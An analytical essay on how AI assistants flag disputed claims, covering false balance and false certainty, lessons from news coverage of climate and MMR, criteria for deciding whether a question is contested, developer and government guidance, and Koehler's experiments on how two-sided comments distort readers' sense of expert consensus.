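# Flagging controversy in AI answers and its effect on what users believe

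## What a controversy flag is and what it can get wrong

A controversy flag is any part of an AI assistant's answer that indicates a claim is disputed. It can be as short as "experts disagree" or as long as a full account of two sides and their arguments. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude constantly answer questions on medicine, economics, climate and politics, and any of those answers may need a flag. A flag can correct a user who thought a disputed question was settled, but it can also make a well-established finding look like an open debate.

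Suppose a user asks whether a carbon tax (a tax on the carbon content of fuels) would cut carbon-dioxide emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Two assistants give the same case for the tax and the same objection to it, but one ends with "experts disagree", while the other ends by saying that nearly all the economists surveyed on this question think the tax is cheaper. Koehler (2016), *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, reports a real survey in which a panel of economists at leading US universities voted on almost exactly this claim, and 93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed.

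On a panel of about forty people, 2% is one person. The Kent Clark Center, which hosts the poll, prints the panel's comments, and the dissenting comment that Koehler used in his experiments came from Edward Lazear of Stanford. He objected that the statement compared "two ineffective approaches", since no sufficient carbon tax was feasible worldwide. That objection hardly defends fuel-economy rules as the cheaper option. "Experts disagree" is true here, but a user who reads nothing else could easily conclude that the profession is evenly divided.

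The ending "experts disagree" is a *bare flag*, a notice of disagreement that doesn't specify how much, among whom or about what. The other assistant closed with a *weight-of-evidence statement*, a sentence or figure showing where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies, given alongside the competing views. It reported an *expert consensus*, the share of qualified people in a field who accept a claim, where that share is high. The *perceived consensus* is what the user then believes that share to be, which may differ greatly from the actual share.

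Evidence and expert opinion are different, even when they support the same conclusion. A weight-of-evidence statement about the carbon tax could cite a modelling study instead of the poll of economists. The World Economic Forum's *Is there a cost effective way to cut carbon?* (2015) describes a study in which stringent fuel-economy standards cost 10% of global economic output in 2050, against 6% for carbon pricing. The poll is easier for most users to understand, but the modelling study is closer to a reason for believing the claim.

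### Three kinds of question

A settled empirical question is a question of fact that the evidence has answered to the satisfaction of nearly everyone qualified to judge. Examples are whether human activity is warming the climate (it is) and whether the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism (it does not). An open empirical question is also about facts, but informed people still disagree about the answer, or the evidence is too thin to decide. The same economists' panel split almost evenly on whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Better data could, in principle, settle that question, but data alone will never settle a dispute about values, such as how much income people today should give up for the sake of people alive in 2100.

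A small change of wording can move a user from one kind of question to another. "Would a carbon tax be cheaper?" is about as close to settled as questions in economics get, but "Should the government bring one in?" depends partly on what the government should aim for. In the modelling study, fuel-economy standards cut the fuel burned by passenger vehicles in 2050 by 47% compared with no policy, while carbon pricing cut it by only 6%. Someone who worries more about dependence on oil than about the cost of cutting carbon could accept that a carbon tax is cheaper and still want the standards. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago made much the same point in his comment on the poll, saying that the claim was almost tautological if the target is carbon but not necessarily true for other aims such as national security.

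An assistant that flags the "should" question as controversial therefore has to say what the disagreement is about. "Economists disagree" would suggest a dispute over costs, when most of the dispute is over aims, on which economists have no special authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour, suggests that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgements and lean towards advice of the form "if X is what you value then do Y". That seems right for mixed questions, because it lets the assistant be firm about the cost comparison and neutral about the goal in the same answer.

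A flag such as "It isn't clear whether this is true" is also ambiguous. It can mean that experts disagree or that the model is uncertain, and either can be true without the other. A model may not reliably recall the melting point of an obscure compound, even though any handbook lists the figure and nobody disputes it. The same model may have high confidence that economists are split on the minimum wage. Calling the melting point "debated" would present the model's uncertainty as a public controversy. It would also mislead the user about what to do next, because the sensible response to a model's uncertainty is to look the fact up, while the sensible response to expert disagreement is to weigh the arguments or wait.

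### False balance and false certainty

*False balance* means presenting two positions as comparably supported when evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. The bare flag on the carbon-tax question does this, or comes very close. *False certainty* means presenting a question as settled when informed people or the evidence are divided. A flat "yes, it costs jobs" or a flat "no" in reply to the minimum-wage question is an example.

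In *A dangerous balancing act*, Grimes (2019) attributes part of the harm done by the MMR scare to false balance. After Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998 that the vaccine was linked to autism, on very weak evidence that later proved fraudulent, campaigners urged non-specialist journalists to report "both sides". By 2000, a tenth of all science stories in the UK were about MMR, and journalists from outside science wrote more than 80% of those. Vaccination fell and measles returned. Because this is a historical account rather than an experiment, it cannot separate the effect of the two-sided format on vaccination from that of the volume of alarming coverage. Still, readers of those stories had little chance of learning how lopsided the evidence was.

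A rule to always or never flag controversy will mislead users whenever some questions are settled and others are open. Suppose an assistant receives a hundred factual questions, seventy of them settled and thirty open. If it adds "experts disagree" to every answer, it creates false balance on the seventy settled questions. Removing the sentence from every answer fixes those but creates false certainty on the thirty open ones. A flag on every answer also carries no information, because users cannot use it to tell the vaccine question from the minimum-wage question.

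An assistant could always state how opinion divides, 93 to 2 in one answer and nearly even in the next. In a sense that assistant always flags, but what it writes depends on the question, so the designer, or the model as it answers, has to find out how opinion divides and can get that wrong. The assistant can still produce false balance or false certainty. For a given level of skill at telling contested questions from settled ones, an assistant that is quicker to flag will produce more false balance and less false certainty. How readily it should flag depends partly on which mistake does more harm. False balance is probably worse for a parent asking about a routine vaccine, while false certainty looks worse for a patient choosing an operation whose benefits surgeons still argue about.

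### What the user can be right or wrong about

We can judge a flag by its effects only if we know which of the user's beliefs it was meant to improve. It could be meant to improve at least three: beliefs about what experts think, whether the claim is true, and how confident to be about it.

People can be right about a claim and wrong about what experts think of it. A British poll from early 2010, cited in the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011), found that one person in seven said the climate was not changing and one in five said that any change was not due to human activity. Yet fewer than half thought that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Even allowing for people who had no opinion, a fair number seem to have accepted that humans are causing climate change without realizing that scientists agree on it. The reverse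 also happens when a user knows that 93% of a panel accept a claim but rejects it anyway. That user's perceived consensus is accurate. The user may even be right about the claim, since experts are sometimes wrong, but rejecting what most experts accept is a poor general policy.

Koehler's experiments mainly measured how readers perceived expert opinion, and only incidentally what they believed themselves. The experiments used written comments from film critics and economists, not AI answers. The main finding was that readers who saw one comment from each side distinguished less sharply between high-consensus and low-consensus issues than readers who saw only the vote count. This does not show that those readers changed their minds about an issue such as carbon taxes.

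*User calibration*, the usual standard for judging confidence, is how closely a user's estimates and confidence match the true state of expert opinion or the true answer. Estimates of expert opinion can be checked directly. Someone who guesses that 60% of the panel backed the carbon tax, when 93% did, is off by 33 percentage points. Confidence in a claim itself has to be checked across many claims, because whether a single claim is true is little evidence of whether 90% was the right level of confidence. If a user says "90% sure" about each of twenty claims, good calibration means about eighteen should turn out to be true. If only twelve do, the user was overconfident, and flags that lowered that confidence would have helped. If all twenty do, the user was if anything too cautious, and the same flags would have made their calibration worse.

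A user's estimates of expert agreement can also be well calibrated on average but poor at *discrimination*, which means separating settled questions from divided ones. Suppose a user has seen so many bare flags that they always guess "about two-thirds of experts agree". That guess might be close to the truth when averaged over many topics, but it doesn't help the user tell which questions are settled. Another user might guess fifteen points too low every time but still rank the questions in the right order. A designer would want to know which of these users an assistant tends to produce, because the remedies differ.

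### The same problem in newspapers and broadcasting

Journalists met all this decades before chatbots did. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 news stories on global warming that ran between 1988 and 2002 in four leading US newspapers, among them the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They coded 340 stories for how they treated the human contribution to warming. In 53% of these, the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything got roughly equal attention. Another 35% gave both views but put the emphasis on the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% emphasised the doubts, and about 6% presented only the human contribution. (Grimes, citing this study, writes that almost all articles gave the two views equal coverage. The figure is just over half.)

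The gap between the newspapers and the scientific reports was not statistically significant in 1988 or 1989, but it was in every year from 1990 onwards. This may be partly because there were few stories in the early years. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a two-sided story can be fair while a question is open and become misleading as the evidence comes in, even if reporters don't change their approach.

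Boykoff and Boykoff also coded how newspapers covered action on warming, and they treated "mandatory and immediate action" as the agreed scientific position. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem in the coverage but rightly objects that this coding mixes what the science says with what people ought to do about it. An assistant that flagged controversy using the same scheme would avoid false balance about the cause of warming but present a partly political choice as a scientific finding.

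The 53% figure is also a poor description of newspapers now. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 pieces on the causes of climate change, 90% represented them accurately and 150, or under 6%, were falsely balanced.

Sharon Dunwoody, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, partly defended balanced news stories in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (2005). Reporters rarely have the time or training to decide which scientist is right, so the profession settled on quoting each source accurately and including the competing views. Reporters mean that the truth is somewhere in the story, but audiences, according to Dunwoody, take balanced stories to mean that "no one knows what's true". Dunwoody does not name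 the experiments behind that remark, and they concerned news stories, but it describes the risk of a bare flag very well.

Dunwoody proposed keeping both views and adding a statement of where "the bulk of evidence and expert thought" lies. The example was a 2005 article in *Science* on whether melting ice could shut down the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. It reported that some scientists thought a shutdown should remain a major concern, but made clear that most of those who knew the subject expected a slowdown at worst. The reporter only had to find out what oceanographers thought, without resolving the scientific question. Another remedy is *forewarning*, which means telling people before they see the two sides that equal airtime does not mean equal evidence.

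The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the broadcaster, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review the BBC's science coverage and published the result in 2011. Jones praised most of the coverage but found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality guidelines in an "over-rigid" way, giving too much attention to marginal opinion on MMR, genetically modified crops and climate change. On climate, he separated the questions much as a good controversy flag would have to. He said the fact of warming was no longer in serious dispute, but its speed and extent were still uncertain and should be reported as unresolved. What to do about it was a policy argument "far from resolved", in which even a group known for casting doubt on the science should have a voice. The Trust accepted his broad findings and backed "due weight", under which critics may still appear but the audience must be able to tell established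 fact from opinion.

Practice changed more slowly. In March 2014, Jones complained that the BBC was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). That July, the Trust published its conclusions on the follow-up to his review. It asked programme makers to try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lies and to make that clear to audiences, which was close to what Dunwoody had proposed.

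## Deciding whether a question is contested

To follow the BBC Trust's advice, a programme maker had to find out what scientists agreed on. Before an AI assistant can flag controversy honestly, it has to do the same, usually within seconds and on any subject a user raises. It also needs a criterion for what makes a question contested.

### What "contested" should mean

The simplest criterion counts a question as contested if people disagree about it. By that standard, the shape of the Earth is contested, and so is whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, because some parents and a few doctors still think it does. An assistant using this criterion would flag almost everything. Counting only loud public disagreement doesn't help much, because it would still include the vaccine question and would miss many real disputes among specialists. Physicists, for example, have argued for about a century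 over what quantum mechanics implies about the world, and most other people have no view on it.

A better criterion is that reasonable, informed people disagree. Philosophers of education have developed this idea because teachers also have to choose between teaching one answer as correct and presenting several as open. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), Michael Hand defends an "epistemic criterion" that he takes from Robert Dearden. Under this criterion, a question is controversial if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it, given the available evidence and arguments. If only one answer is reasonable, teachers should teach it as correct. Hand argues mainly that schools should teach pupils to fit their beliefs to the evidence, and that presenting a well-supported answer as one opinion among several teaches them the opposite.

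Hand contrasts this with a behavioural criterion (people are observed to disagree) and a political one. Under the political criterion, a teacher should leave open any moral question that the shared values of a liberal democracy don't settle, however strong the arguments on one side. The choice of criterion can change what schools should teach. Hand has argued that they should teach that there is nothing morally wrong with homosexuality, because the arguments against it fail, even though many people still accept those arguments.

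One objection is that someone has to judge what goes against reason, and in a classroom that is the teacher, who may be wrong. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, in *The Controversy over Controversies* (2014), object to using one criterion for every case and argue for "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher defends an answer but leaves pupils room to disagree. An assistant could do something similar by giving its view of the evidence and the main reason someone might reject that view.

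For an assistant, the epistemic criterion is easier to defend on facts than on values, because outsiders can check a factual verdict against surveys of experts and reviews of the evidence but have no comparable check on a moral one. One company's moral verdict may also reach a very large number of people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, argues that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. That is a reason for restraint on values, but it can't mean treating every moral question as open, since hardly anyone wants an assistant to be neutral about slavery.

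### Why visible disagreement is a poor signal

Someone who knows only that two qualified people disagree is sensible to suspend judgement. But the two may not be representative, and sometimes an interested party has sought one of them out. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) gives several examples. In 1998 a public-relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to recruit and train five independent scientists for media work, and proposed measuring its success partly by the percentage of media articles that raised questions about climate science. The tobacco industry had done much the same over second-hand smoke, with a team of consultants and academics whom it expected to appear on talk shows, often in debates.

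These experts can be hard to dismiss. In 2009 BBC Two broadcast a debate between Robert Watson, a chief scientific adviser in the British government, and Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist and the first director of the US Satellite Weather Service. Shapiro doubts that a lay viewer could have told which of them spoke for the consensus. Newspapers were also a poor guide to how many scientists held each view. From 2000 to 2010, when nearly all active climate researchers accepted the core findings, the top ten US newspapers cited Singer and Frederick Seitz, two of the most prominent sceptics, 31% as often as the most-cited scientist on the other side. A language model trained on those newspapers, or searching them, could easily overestimate how many scientists dissented.

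Visible disagreement can still be informative, and Shapiro's formal model gives the conditions under which it is. In the model, a voter chooses a policy, and the best choice depends on a claim that is equally likely to be true or false before any evidence comes in. Experts who have studied the question either all agree, in which case they are right, or split evenly. A parameter γ (gamma), between ½ and 1, measures how likely the science is to be decisive. Experts are unanimous with probability 2γ − 1 and split with probability 2(1 − γ), so a randomly chosen expert is right with probability γ.

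Two interest groups want opposite policies. Each sees how the experts divide and decides whether to hire one to speak for its side. An expert who takes the job loses professional standing, and loses more when more colleagues disagree, so hiring a dissenter from a unanimous profession is expensive. A journalist then asks a random expert for an opinion and asks the group that opposes that opinion for a reply. The story carries both views if that group has an expert, and one view if it doesn't. After reading the story, the voter sets the policy at a number from 0 to 1, equal to the probability they give to the fact being true. The voter's loss is the squared distance between that number and the truth (1 if the fact is true, 0 if it is false), so a voter who learns nothing chooses ½ and loses ¼.

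For example, let γ be 0.95, so experts are unanimous nine times in ten. Suppose moving the policy from 0 to 1 is worth 1 to the group that wants it. In the same units, let hiring an expert cost 0.8 when the whole profession is on the other side and 0.2 when it is split. Suppose also that the voter takes a one-sided story to mean experts agree and a two-sided story to mean they are split.

A group facing unanimous opposition could then pay 0.8 to turn a one-sided story into a two-sided one. That would move the policy halfway towards its goal, which is worth only 0.5, so the group does not hire. When experts are split, the same move is worth 0.5, but the journalist calls the group only if the random expert took the other side, which happens half the time. The expected gain is 0.25 and the cost is 0.2, so the group hires. Two sides therefore appear only when experts are divided, and the voter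 reads the stories correctly. The expected loss is 0.025, compared with 0.0475 if the journalist had reported one random expert and never called anyone else, so balance leaves the voter better informed in this case.

If the policy is worth twice as much to both groups and the costs stay the same, moving the policy halfway is worth 1, more than the 0.8 that a dissenter from a unanimous profession costs. Both groups therefore have an expert whatever the profession thinks, so every story has two sides and the voter learns nothing. The expected loss rises to 0.25, ten times what it was and about five times the loss from hearing one random expert.

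In the general case, balanced reporting stops informing the voter altogether when *C* < ½ and *c* < γ − ½. Here *C* is the cost of hiring an expert to speak against a unanimous profession, and *c* is the cost of hiring one when experts are split, doubled because the journalist calls only half the time. Both are measured relative to the stakes, so higher stakes make both smaller.

The condition on γ is the surprising one, because it means that better science can leave the public worse informed. When experts usually agree, an unchallenged expert is very persuasive, so an interest group gains a lot by making sure that no expert goes unchallenged. If the stakes stay doubled but γ falls to 0.65, experts are unanimous only three times in ten. An unchallenged expert then moves the voter only from 0.5 to 0.65, and a rebuttal reverses that 0.15 shift, which is worth 0.3 at the doubled stakes. Since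 the journalist calls only half the time when experts are split, the expected gain is 0.15 against a cost of 0.2. Both groups can stay out, and the voter at least learns what one expert thinks. The expected loss is about 0.23, slightly less than with the more decisive science.

Shapiro also explains why journalists might present both sides even when doing so informs nobody. A partisan journalist has no reason to invite a rebuttal when a randomly chosen expert happens to take the journalist's preferred side, so journalists can show they are non-partisan by always inviting one. AI developers are often accused of political bias and may well feel a similar pressure to give two-sided answers, but this extends a model about the press to a different setting.

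The evidence for the model is only suggestive. Shapiro finds that Americans who followed more news knew more plain facts about politics and science but were no more likely to believe in climate change. In a small sample of countries, where journalists were less concerned about balance, climate sceptics got less coverage and the public was less sceptical. Neither comparison shows that balanced reporting caused the doubt, partly because countries differ in many other ways.

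An assistant is in a better position than the journalist in the model because it can look up how opinion divides across a whole profession instead of relying on one phone call. Where it can't, it can use the stakes to judge how much to read into a visible dispute. If archaeologists disagree about the date of a Bronze Age eruption, the field probably is divided, since nobody stands to gain much by paying for a dissenter. A dispute over the safety of a profitable chemical is much weaker evidence of a divided field, because industry may be paying the dissenters, though they could still be right.

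### Working through a question

Suppose a woman of 42 asks an assistant whether she should have a mammogram to screen for breast cancer. The assistant should start by splitting the question into its factual and value parts. The factual part is how many deaths screening prevents among women in their forties and how many healthy women it sends for further tests. The value part is whether a small cut in the risk of dying is worth a much larger chance of a false alarm, which is for her to judge. Some questions have no disputed factual part, and for those the assistant needs to explain only the choice.

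The next step is to identify the relevant experts, who in this case are mainly epidemiologists and people who run screening trials. Being an eminent scientist isn't enough. Seitz was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, but his field was solid-state physics. The assistant should decide who counts as an expert before looking at what they conclude. Otherwise, it may count only the people who give the answer it expects.

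Even then, the result can depend on which field's experts are counted. In the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers, most specialists in the philosophy of religion lean towards belief in God, while most philosophers overall lean against it. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who already believe are also more likely to take up the subject. An assistant asked what philosophers think about God should probably give both results.

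Once the assistant has identified the experts, it needs a measure of their opinion. A poll is the most direct, but few questions have one, and in a small poll one person's answer can look like the view of a group. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question by a stated method, so it measures the evidence rather than expert opinion. An assessment report, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), reflects both, because a panel of specialists reads the research for a whole field and agrees on a summary. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding by the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

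Polls of experts and reviews of the evidence can give different results. If nearly all doctors recommend a practice that no good trial has tested, a poll would show a consensus even though a review would show almost no good evidence. The assistant should report both if it can. If it finds no poll, review or assessment, it should tell the user that it doesn't know how expert opinion divides. Guessing from the number of articles on each side would bring back the problem in Shapiro's model.

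The substance of the dissenters' objection also matters, as the lone economist's comment on the carbon tax showed. Singer told a Senate panel in 2000 that there was no appreciable warming of the climate. A scientist who accepts the warming but expects less of it by 2100 has a very different objection, yet "some scientists disagree about climate change" would cover both. Much of the disagreement about mammograms is over how to weigh benefits against harms, so flagging the whole question as contested would make the trial evidence look shakier than it is.

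Finally, the assistant has to check the date of the advice it relies on. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on screening, recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 50 and left the decision to the individual before that. In 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40. An assistant that relied on the 2016 advice would give a 42-year-old American an outdated answer, and it might do so confidently because people have had longer to write about the older advice.

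This procedure doesn't set a percentage at which agreement becomes consensus, and any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. It makes little sense to flag a question with 79% agreement as contested and treat one with 81% as settled. When the assistant has a figure, it can usually report it, and the label then matters much less.

### What developers and governments prescribe

OpenAI announced the newest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The spec is organised around five values, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists as being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care. Mowshowitz notes that these values often conflict. They can conflict when an AI decides whether to flag a controversy, because honesty is a reason to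 tell the user that the evidence is lopsided, while concern for the user's agency may be a reason to set out the views and let the user decide.

The 2025 versions were more specific. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that the February 2025 text had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". Under it, the assistant should describe significant views fairly and give them attention in proportion to their empirical support and acceptance. That rules out equal space for a fringe view, but a claim may have strong evidence and little public acceptance, and the rule didn't specify whose acceptance counts. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) also listed expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, but that covers the model's own doubt rather than doubt among experts.

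OpenAI called the Spec "inherently underspecified" in a project that compared people's rankings of model answers with the rankings implied by the Spec, citing as an example a line about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Worked examples could clarify such lines, but Mowshowitz complains that many of those added in the new Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

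Anthropic puts more weight on judgement than on rules. In the January 2026 text, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions, to stay factually accurate on sensitive ones, and to try to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Naming both kinds of consensus usefully separates disputes about facts from disputes about values, but the passage doesn't specify whose consensus matters. Climate scientists agree on the cause of climate change while Americans as a whole don't, so Claude could follow the wording and treat the question as either contested or settled. An earlier test in the same passage, whether "reasonable people disagree", is closer to Hand's criterion and can give a different result again.

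Balance and accuracy can also conflict when a political question has a fairly clear factual answer, as the carbon-tax question does. Elsewhere in the document, Askell and colleagues count deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, which would rule out "experts disagree" as a dodge. They also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, but give no test for what a good reason is. Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off balanced perspectives, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice, so the absence of a flag in such a product isn't evidence that a question is uncontested.

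Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets out two principles for the AI models the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", models must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be non-partisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

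The truth-seeking principle is a reasonable rule for flags as far as it goes, because it ties uncertainty to the state of reliable information and not to how many people are arguing. But it leaves open who decides which information is reliable. Similarly, the neutrality principle gives no method for telling a dogma from a finding that one party dislikes. The order also names a dogma from one side of politics, which is itself a position on a contested matter. A cautious vendor might flag any finding its government customer disliked, which would create false balance.

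### Models as judges of controversy

None of these rules will work unless the model can tell which questions are contested. One way to test this is to give it questions that people have already labelled. *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset of Quora questions with human labels for controversy. Such labels help identify topics that need careful handling, but they mostly record whether a question looks controversial to the labeller, which is close to the criterion that people disagree. A model could therefore match the labels very well and still put the vaccine question in the same class as the minimum wage.

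A test of the epistemic criterion would need labels taken from expert polls or systematic reviews. It should also include many questions where the level of public disagreement differs from the level of expert disagreement, such as vaccine safety, which is settled among experts but loudly disputed in public, and the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which experts dispute with little public argument. Otherwise a model could do well just by detecting how heated the public argument is. There is some reason to expect this, because much of the text models learn from is public argument, but that is a guess about how they classify questions.

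Some questions would be difficult even for a model that followed the whole procedure, partly because a consensus can be wrong. Shapiro's model excludes this possibility by assuming that experts are unanimous only when they are right. In 2000, for example, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that infants at high risk of allergies not eat peanuts until age three. A trial of 640 high-risk infants, published in 2015, found that avoiding peanuts made an allergy to them more likely. Among children who had shown no sensitivity to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided it were allergic at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it regularly.

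This was not yet known in 2005, and an assistant would have been right to report what paediatricians recommended. It could also have added that no large trial had tested the advice. The main practical reason to look at the evidence as well as expert opinion is that agreement based on many good studies seldom reverses, while agreement based on plausible reasoning is more likely to. Users can't tell from a poll alone which kind of agreement it reflects. They may also lose trust if they are told only that experts agree and the advice later changes.

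Expert bodies in different countries can also disagree. The British health service first invites women for breast screening between 50 and 53 and then every three years, while the American task force now advises screening every two years from 40. Both have access to the same published trials, so much of the gap probably comes from how they weigh false alarms and cost, which is a question of values. An assistant that knows where the user lives should give the local advice first. If the user's decision depends on the trade-off, it should also mention the other body's advice and explain why the two differ, because saying only that "health authorities disagree" would suggest that somebody has misread the evidence.

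Topics newer than a model's training data are even harder. In April 2020 the World Health Organization did not recommend masks for healthy people in the general population. In June it advised governments to encourage them in places such as public transport where people couldn't keep their distance. A model whose training data ended in May would have reported the older advice as current. Web search partly fixes this, but on a new topic it will mostly find news stories, since polls and systematic reviews take months or years to appear. News stories are most likely to show two sides, whatever experts think, when a lot of money depends on the answer. The safest answer then describes what the main expert bodies have announced, gives the dates, and tells the user that nobody has yet measured how opinion divides.

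## What presenting two sides does to readers' picture of expert opinion

An assistant that knows how experts divide on a question can give only the number of experts on each side, or it can add an argument from each. The arguments help readers who want to know why experts disagree, but readers may remember two people arguing and forget the numbers. Koehler designed experiments about the opinions of film critics and economists to test whether this happens, and every participant saw exactly how the experts divided. Most other researchers who have studied the question used news articles, so applying any of these results to AI answers is an extrapolation.

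### Readers who already have the count

For the first three studies, Koehler chose ten films from Metacritic, a website that combines professional reviews into a score from 0 to 100. Critics agreed that five of the films were good and were divided over the other five. Participants didn't know the titles. For each film, the control group saw a table with the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews, then estimated the overall score. The balance group saw the same table followed by an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, both labelled as such.

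In all three studies, the balance group separated the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply than the control group did, even though the excerpts should have made almost no difference. If nearly all the critics liked a film, its harshest review adds very little to what the table already shows about its score. The effect sizes (*d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups) were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

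The effect was largest in the third study, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. Koehler infers that conflicting comments could matter more in ordinary reading, where a disagreement may draw more attention than a table. This is plausible, but he was comparing separate studies rather than randomly assigned groups.

The effects look much smaller in points on the 100-point scale. In the first study, the control group put the good films at 90.0 on average and the mediocre ones at 54.6, while the balance group put them at 88.4 and 54.1. The gap between good and mediocre films shrank by about one point in that study, by less than half a point in the second, and by nearly five points in the third. The *d* values are larger partly because Koehler first adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings over the scale. Even in the third study, people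 who read both excerpts placed the good films 30 points above the mediocre ones.

How Koehler excluded participants is also a problem. He dropped anyone who failed an attention check, and anyone whose estimates did not separate the good films from the mediocre ones by a minimum amount, even though that separation was the outcome he was measuring. Together, the two rules removed 11 of 195 participants in the first study, 25 of 300 in the second and 20 of 301 in the third. If the conflicting excerpts badly confused a few people, the second rule would have removed them and made the effect look smaller than it was. But excluding people based on the outcome can also leave groups that are no longer comparable, which could have made the effect look larger.

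The economics study did not use that rule. Koehler recruited 402 people online and dropped only the nine who left a key question blank. Each of the remaining 393 saw one of four statements, along with the percentages of economists on the panel who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
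| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare ("surge pricing") | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

The balance group also read two comments from economists, one agreeing with the statement and one disagreeing. Everyone then rated the panel's level of agreement on a seven-point scale, estimated the chance that two panel members picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. The last two answers follow almost directly from the table. For the carbon tax, the chance of a match is a little over 85% and the prediction should be 18 or 19 economists. For the minimum wage, the chance is about a third and the prediction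 should be seven or eight.

When Koehler combined the three answers, the comments had lowered perceived agreement a good deal on the two high-consensus statements and very little on the other two. If there were no real difference between those effects, one this large would turn up in about one in a thousand such studies (p = 0.001). The difference was still modest, accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in people's answers. Critics of false balance would expect this pattern, because one comment from each side fairly represents a panel that splits 38 to 36 but badly misrepresents one that splits 93 to 2.

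The result was weaker on the question about 20 further economists, where the same difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). This matters because that question comes closest to measuring what share of experts readers think agree. Perhaps readers kept the percentage in mind but still came away with a vaguer feeling that the experts disagreed. Or the comments may have lowered the predictions by an amount too small for this study to detect.

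Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments lowered these ratings too for the high-consensus statements. A reader who sees that 93% of a panel accepts a claim can therefore become less willing to act on the panel's view after reading one objection.

The objections on those two statements were weak. The one on the carbon tax was largely irrelevant, and the economist who dissented on surge pricing called it "probably a good policy" but noted that some people would lose. If objections this weak lowered perceived agreement, the label "an expert who disagreed" may have influenced readers more than the argument under it. This can't be confirmed from the study, because Koehler did not vary the strength of the objections.

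He did vary the order, but it made no detectable difference to perceived agreement whether readers saw the percentages before or after the comments, or which comment came first. The only sign of an order effect was on the policy question, where the average rating was 3.25 when the supporting comment came first and 2.87 when the dissenting one did. This was one positive result among several tests, so it could easily be a fluke. Designers of AI assistants therefore can't count on fixing the problem by moving the percentages to the top or bottom of the answer.

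### Why two comments can outweigh a count

Koehler designed his study to test whether the effect exists rather than to explain it, but he proposes four mechanisms. One is that people don't sufficiently account for how the examples they see were chosen. He cites an older experiment in which people saw an interview with a prison guard. They knew the interviewer had picked him because he was unusually cruel, but they still drew conclusions from him about prison guards in general. An economist picked because he dissents could mislead readers in the same way.

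Another possibility is that readers' estimates are pulled towards the midpoint. A reader who hears from one supporter and one opponent may divide the whole profession into two camps, start from an even split, and then adjust too little when the table shows 93 to 2. On the minimum wage, the midpoint is nearly right, so the pull would do no harm. This fits the economics results, but so would readers neglecting how the comments were chosen, since both would move estimates towards half. Koehler suggests separating the two by showing comments in proportion to how many experts hold each view, which should shift the midpoint. For the carbon tax, this would take more than forty supporting comments for each dissenting one, so it suits an experiment better than an AI answer.

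Readers may also take a clash between two experts as a sign that the topic is generally uncertain, and people who feel unsure tend to give less extreme estimates. In an earlier experiment by Koehler and two colleagues, people who saw the arguments on both sides of a legal case were less confident about the outcome than people who saw only one side, but their predictions were more accurate. Lower confidence was an improvement in that experiment. It was a mistake in the economics study only because the table had already shown readers the distribution of opinion, which two comments could not make less certain.

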